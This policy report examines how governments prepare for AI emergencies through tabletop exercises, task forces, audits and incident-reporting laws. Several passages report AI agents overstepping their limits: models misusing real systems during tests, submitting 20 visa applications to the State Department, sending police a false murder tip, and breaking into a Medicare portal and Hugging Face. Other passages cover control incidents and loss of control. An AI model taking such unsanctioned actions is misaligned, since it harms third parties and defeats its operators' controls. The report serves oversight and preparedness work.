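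In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government had funded the model's developer and had some influence over it. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The table shows how this release affected some of the measures that participants raised.

| Measure | Against misuse of FlowGPT | Against misuse of the open-weight rival |
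|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use the model | Works if the developer cooperates | Doesn't reach copies that people have downloaded |
| Make public funding depend on the developer sharing information | Gives the government leverage | Gives it none over a competitor it doesn't fund |
| Simulate attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses | Helps | Helps |
| Give the most exposed organisations specific advice | Helps | Helps |

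A group that had spent its first turn negotiating with FlowGPT's developer therefore found that work of little use in the second. The measures that still worked were those that protect possible victims, and those take time. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the officials couldn't tell which systems to protect first. A second turn like this is useful because it shows officials that their plan relies on a single company's cooperation.

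The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and without an agreed threshold it was hard to tell when they had become a national emergency. The officials also had a political reason to hesitate, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had promoted as a national asset. A trigger agreed beforehand, such as attacks that stop emergency care at three hospitals on one day, would have let them skip most of that debate.

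### Exercises by governments and companies

Governments have also begun to hold their own AI exercises, though they publish little about them. In the US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, executives from 14 technology companies and officers from US Cyber Command considered a 2027 war in the Pacific in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the exercise as closer to a seminar than a simulation. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers then asked questions.

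The Army's account is more useful than most because it covers what happened next. Officials planned to buy some existing AI tools quickly, with money set aside beforehand, and to try them in two cyber defence units. The general in charge of the Army's cyber forces wrote down 19 points, none of them a product, and told his staff to work out how much freedom AI agents should have in peace and in war. These were still plans when he described them. Asking technology executives what the Army should do and then buying tools that came out of the discussion also creates an obvious conflict of interest, even if the tools are good.

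In July 2026, members of two US House committees played the United States in an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had an AI agent play China, and describes the exercise in *Red Kraken*. Over three moves, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, from ports to logistics software, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than the other side. The Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated its attacks on the ports and then shifted towards whatever the Americans had left exposed.

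CSIS concluded that the agent imitated Beijing effectively, and that Congress should test draft laws against agents like it. One game can't establish that the imitation was accurate, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done. The scoring rule also explains part of the result. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on each target, the attacker would need six to win one, and so could win any five it chose. Any competent attacker, human or AI, will do well under such rules if it sees the defences first. A more useful lesson for Congress is that an opponent can learn a country's priorities from what it defends.

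Finance ministries may be the next to run exercises. Japan's finance minister said in October 2026 that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, would hold tabletop drills on AI risks to the financial system, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The ministers had not announced a date.

AI companies are also rehearsing, partly for the political backlash after a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Much of their preparation goes into educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds preparedness exercises on a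 range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Companies reasonably plan for public anger, and they may well privately practise containing a model too. But a government can't assume that they do, or that their plans fit its own. The easiest way to find out is a joint exercise in which the company has to call the government and the government has to respond. If the company's lawyers would delay that call for nine days, as in the stolen-model scenario, officials should learn this before a theft.

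### Problems that recur

Players in these exercises repeatedly found that they couldn't check what others told them. In Two Moonshots, they couldn't verify the claim of a company seeking public support that it had built AGI, and in Europe, they couldn't verify a developer's assessment of its own model. The Robot Insurgency players noted that most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, and that the government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. Shamir and colleagues' participants wanted independent technical expertise, and saw public funding and procurement as a way to make developers share more information. A government that is about to fund an AI company should require this sharing in the contract, because that is when it has the most leverage.

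American players asked most clearly for better attribution, but the European sessions suggest that it wouldn't be enough. Officials there knew from the start that criminals were using FlowGPT, yet they still struggled to decide whether the attacks amounted to a crisis. A government therefore needs both a way to identify attackers and a threshold for acting before it has identified them.

Working with allies was also difficult in the exercises. European officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only within a small trusted group or more widely, possibly even with adversaries, and found that negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The American players who wanted a channel to Beijing faced a harder version of this problem, because a government that tells a rival about a dangerous agent may also reveal which of its own systems are vulnerable. Officials could decide in advance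 what such a warning would include. For example, it could explain how to recognise the agent without saying where it got in.

### How much the exercises show

The groups were small, and most players were not people who would make the real decisions. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 were in one group. Four runs are also too few to show how officials in general would behave. If only half of all such groups would ask for a particular capability, all four would still ask for it about one time in 16. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a different approach, in which researchers design games as experiments and collect data from large numbers of players. This gives better statistics, but the games must have simple moves, so they are poorly suited to testing practical details such as whether a real department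 has the right telephone number.

Designers also choose the crisis and partly shape the players' answers. If the story has AI agents taking over the water supply, the players will ask for a backup water supply. RAND gave players a set of possible actions to discuss, and its notetakers recorded capabilities that players implied as well as those they named. Donors concerned about AI risk helped pay for the series, although RAND says they have no influence over its findings. The findings may still be right, but a long list of capabilities that players wanted is weak evidence of which ones matter most.

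The usual reply to complaints about sample size is that exercises are for finding gaps, not for estimating how likely a crisis is. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". The reply is a good one when the players are the right officials. If one group of them can't find the legal power to disconnect a data centre, the government has a problem and doesn't need to repeat the exercise to confirm it. The reply is weaker when the players are analysts and former officials, who may not know about a plan that exists. When the Robot Insurgency players said that the United States had no adequate plan, someone with access to the classified plans should have checked.

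Smith and colleagues intend to give players in later runs some of the capabilities that earlier players lacked, such as quick attribution. That would be more informative than another list of missing capabilities. If groups with quick attribution still couldn't agree on a response, the government would learn before paying for it that it might not be enough.

Little research has tested whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed studies from health care, where exercises are common, and found that they mostly measured participants' knowledge or confidence. Confidence is easy to measure, but it may be harmful if the plan is bad.

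British experience suggests that exercises can identify the right problem and still not lead anyone to fix it. In 2016 officials rehearsed their response to an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, and to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The report on Cygnus concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The COVID-19 inquiry later found that the government had not learned enough from its past exercises. The inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017 found that the police had declared a possible marauding terrorist attack without telling the fire and ambulance services. The police had made much the same mistake in a large exercise a year earlier.

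Exercises may still be worth holding because they cost so little. Suppose one costs £50,000 in design and staff time. Even the more sceptical expert in the stolen-model example would expect a loss of £20 million a year. The exercise would pay for itself within a year if it reduced that loss by 0.25 per cent, for instance by helping officials reach a decision a few hours sooner. But this saving depends on somebody fixing the problems officials find. In Manchester, the police had already held the exercise and the mistake remained.

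## Assigning ownership, information and independent checks

If an exercise shows that government lawyers need six hours to confirm a minister's powers, somebody has to get the legal opinion written in advance, and somebody else has to check that it exists. A government also has to decide who will take charge in a real AI emergency and how that person will get the evidence that AI companies hold. Britain settled most of these questions for floods long ago, but they are still open for AI, and the United States has changed its answers several times since September 2026.

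### One central unit or many departments

Suppose an AI agent running in a British data centre shuts down a water company's pumps. The environment department knows the water company, the technology department knows the AI developer, and the health department has to keep hospitals open. If each department plans for its own sector, the people writing the plans will know the sector and whom to call. But each department may assume that another will deal with the agent. A central unit could decide in advance which department is responsible, though it would know less about each sector and would have to compete with other crises for the prime minister's attention.

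It is probably best for a central unit to deal with the cause of an AI incident and for departments to deal with the consequences. If an AI agent attacked a water supply, the unit would trace the agent and call the developer while the environment department got water to people. If the same agent then attacked a hospital, the unit would already be looking for it.

Britain assigns each risk to a lead department, which plans for it and leads the response. When an emergency involves several departments, the Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate coordinates them. The health department was responsible for pandemic risk, but COVID-19 also closed schools and businesses. Hallett's COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country and making the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them.

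Several British bodies share the work on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps the AI risk register and houses AISI, which tests models. GO-Science writes scenarios, and the NCSC helps victims of cyberattacks. AISI and GO-Science can advise but can't issue orders. Officials announced in October that they were drawing up a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm, but it is still unclear who would be responsible for a sudden AI emergency. Before the plan is finished, ministers could publish a single page naming a lead and a deputy for each kind of AI emergency, such as a stolen model or an agent that nobody can stop.

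### Inside or outside the intelligence services

The American director of national intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force. There are good reasons to put intelligence officials in charge, since they may learn that a foreign service is trying to steal a model's weights, and companies can tell them about a weakness without making it public. But an engineer at a water company usually has no security clearance, so can't read a secret warning, and outside scientists can't check secret reasoning.

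Britain's NCSC is a compromise, because it is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ but publishes advice that anyone can use. AISI sits outside the intelligence services and publishes many of its results.

How much a government publishes should depend on what readers could do with the information. A terrorist might use a full set of biology results to choose a model, and a working cyberattack should stay secret until developers have fixed the flaw it exploits. A government can usually publish its test methods and say whether any model reached a threshold. Publication also lets outsiders check the work, as Fithian did with METR's data.

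### Access by agreement or by law

Governments can get evidence from AI companies by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, evaluate their models before release. Officials can negotiate and change such agreements quickly, and engineers may explain more to a partner than to a regulator. But a company can delay or refuse, and British ministers have had to work to keep AISI's access to unreleased models.

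Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

Few companies would refuse access if they faced a heavy fine, but the threat may lead them to have lawyers check every answer they give. A government could instead use voluntary agreements for everyday testing and keep a legal power to require access when a company refuses. Its staff would then get candid explanations in normal times, and no company could stop a test by withdrawing its cooperation. Officials also need enough expertise to know what to ask for.

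### The American task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

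The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The window closes on 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Those areas match the cyber, biological and loss-of-control threats fairly well, but they leave out a financial crash.

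Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took on the job of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

A week earlier, Anthropic had told the government that its models had misused several real systems during tests. The task force responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

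Emil Michael has threatened to use tools including export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls could cost an AI company much of its foreign business, so the government seems unlikely to impose them over one late report. A smaller penalty that officials would be willing to use might work better.

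### What six companies have promised

The task force's main agreement with companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding".

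The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the ones described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
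| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House said the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). That is a sensible priority after the break-ins of 2026.

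The timetable is less sensible. Auditors could start a month before there are any standards to audit against. The board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, too early to confirm anything more than that the standards exist. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The companies will also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, so an auditor that finds serious faults may lose a client. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asked who would audit the auditors. It is a good question, though her company sells this kind of assessment and might gain from strict rules about who may do it. Congress faced the same problem after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. For AI, the government could begin by setting minimum qualifications for auditors and requiring them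 to send their findings to the government and the company at the same time.

### Two criticisms of the American arrangements

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American hospitals, utilities and other essential services defend their computers, but it has had no visible part in the task force. Experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure without CISA. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players didn't know whom to call at such companies.

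CISA does have some role in the government's work on AI. In October, it published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on AI incidents during training and testing. But contributing to guidance does not give it a place at the meeting where officials decide whom to warn.

CAISI's independence is a bigger worry. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is still officially an independent part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its last permanent director resigned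 after a few months, his predecessor lasted only days, and the centre has had no permanent director since.

Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer questions about the centre, and instead cited the new task force and the risk report it had commissioned.

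Both sides may be right, because a testing body can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The worst part of the arrangement is its informality. If a White House official phones the centre and asks it to drop a finding, there may be no record of the request. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each completed test within, say, 60 days, unless the commerce secretary gives written reasons for a delay.

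### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress has told the Pentagon to forecast advanced AI and plan for it. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must analyse where AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence, and what America's adversaries might do with it. It must also write a strategy for adopting advanced AI that lets people override it. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, so its conclusions should reach people who can act on them.

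The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months and deliver its report by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. The main part of the report must be public, but it may have a classified annex. This format is a good model for similar work.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, see a risk that the committee becomes a box-checking exercise. The law gives it no staff or budget, its busy members may send subordinates, and it might meet only three or four times before it reports. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether the committee had been set up, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, and Basumallik and colleagues hope that more members of Congress will keep asking, especially in the 11 months between the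 report and the committee's end.

A related section of the same act sets a slower timetable for checking the AI that the Pentagon already uses. A team has until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing models, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The 2028 deadline comes two years after the law passed, which is a long time given how fast AI is improving. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could exclude a powerful planning tool that 50 senior officers use.

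### What incident-reporting laws deliver

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken into someone else's system, as Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*. State and European laws cover some incidents, and in their October guidance NIST, the NSA and CISA ask for voluntary reports of others.

| Rule | What companies report | How soon | To whom |
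|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
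| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | NIST, the NSA and CISA |

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly qualified under the state laws, so a government that relied on those laws might not have heard about any of the breakouts.

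The federal guidance has a much better definition. As *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains, a control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one and sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. This appears to be a control incident, although nobody was hurt and the department said its systems were never compromised. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing the same thing, that is not a control incident, because the agent followed somebody's instructions. The two kinds of incident also have different remedies, so it is useful to count them separately.

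A legal deadline for reporting an incident usually starts when the company discovers it, which may be long after it happened. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If a company takes 70 days to discover an incident and another 15 to report it, the government learns of it after 85 days. Cutting the reporting deadline to three days shortens the total by 14 per cent, to 73 days. Halving the time to discovery instead shortens it by 41 per cent, to 50 days. A reporting law should therefore also require companies to keep reliable logs and search them regularly. Under the federal guidance, logs should be hard to tamper with.

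Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which describes what failed and who knew about it, would be as useful to somebody suing the company as to the government. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while staying silent carries a 20 per cent chance of being found out and fined $30 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $6 million, so it is cheaper. The government could make silence more expensive than reporting by raising the fine above $50 million, or by raising the chance of discovery above one in three, for example by protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which at a 20 per cent chance of discovery adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence.

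Making it safer to report would also help. American aviation officials waive penalties for many unintentional violations if a pilot promptly reports them to a NASA-run system. An AI law could similarly stop people from using a company's report against it in court, while still letting them prove the same facts with other evidence.

The people who receive a report must also be able to act on it. California's emergency office will publish yearly summaries without naming companies, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to stop a model. It could pass a warning to someone who has that power, if anyone does. Governments also sometimes make reporting harder than it needs to be. When an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised for the delay. A government that wants quick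 reports should publish an address that someone monitors day and night.

The European law has produced the clearest result so far. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the law required the report, because the hack caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also think the law's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A ruling on these legal questions would clarify what every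 developer has to report.

### China's emergency system

China already has a national emergency system that it can extend to AI, with four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Chinese authorities are applying these phases to advanced AI but are still developing concrete methods for prevention and warning. The paper suggests borrowing from Western companies' safety policies.

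Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. These rules would presumably cover an AI agent breaking into a Chinese power company, so Beijing might hear about it days before an American state government heard about a similar case.

But short deadlines don't guarantee honest reports. In 2003 China's health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts after officials under-reported SARS cases in the capital. Officials who expect punishment for bad news have a reason to hide it, and a country where journalists and opposition politicians can't investigate freely has fewer ways to discover what they hid. A Western government that copied the one-hour deadline would still need those outside checks.

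### Checking whether governments are prepared

Audit offices can ask departments for evidence and publish what they find. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress. Its report of 14 October 2026, *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, examined whether the Pentagon was following its own principles for the responsible use of AI. GAO found that the office in charge had problems with staffing and collaboration, and recommended that the office define who does what in its forum for resolving such issues and how often the forum should meet.

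The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). At that time the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the office, compared with about 38 if every post were filled. The comparison is rough because the military services carry out many of the checks themselves, but three people can't examine many of these uses closely.

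The chief AI officer's position in the Pentagon hierarchy is also a concern. Until August 2025, the officer reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. The officer now reports to Michael, the research under secretary, and the department's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. Staff may find it harder to object to a fast-moving project when their own chief is responsible for speed.

GAO also follows up on its old recommendations, which is probably the most useful part of its work for emergency planning. It recorded that the Pentagon had acted on one by setting up a yearly review of whether its AI strategy needs updating. GAO had also recommended a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce. In 2024 the Pentagon said it would classify the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money, and a year later GAO had received no further information. GAO can't end such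 delays itself, so in its October report it also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations.

Britain's National Audit Office does similar work for Parliament. Its *Government cyber resilience* (2025) used results from GovAssure, a programme in which independent assessors check what departments say about their own systems. The assessors found significant gaps in 58 critical government IT systems. Departments were already responsible for those systems, which shows why an owner shouldn't be the only one to judge its own work.

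Legislators can also get information that a government hasn't volunteered. A British minister, answering a question in Parliament, revealed that loss of control was on a separate AI risk register. Legislators can force a public answer, but they rarely have time to check the details.

Expert panels have more technical knowledge. The President's science advisers should be able to tell whether a plan for containing a model makes sense, but the President appoints them, so they may not feel free to criticise his task force. Panels also depend on the evidence they receive. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, but a company with more to hide might have refused.

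Red teams try to make a plan fail, which can expose faults that don't show on paper. The Cabinet Office used one in its 2026 test of emergency capabilities. Hallett wanted to go further and create an independent body, set up by law, to assess how prepared the country is for major emergencies. The Cabinet Office decides how much the public learns about its own test, but this body could choose what to examine and publish its own conclusions.

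This kind of accountability is possible even when the details are secret. Suppose an exercise on a stolen model finds 20 faults. The central unit gives each one an owner and a deadline, and the auditor checks every repair by repeating the part of the exercise that failed. The auditor can then publish that 12 repairs work, three don't and five are more than three months late. Parliament could ask the responsible minister about the eight unrepaired faults, and an attacker would not learn from the report what any of them were.
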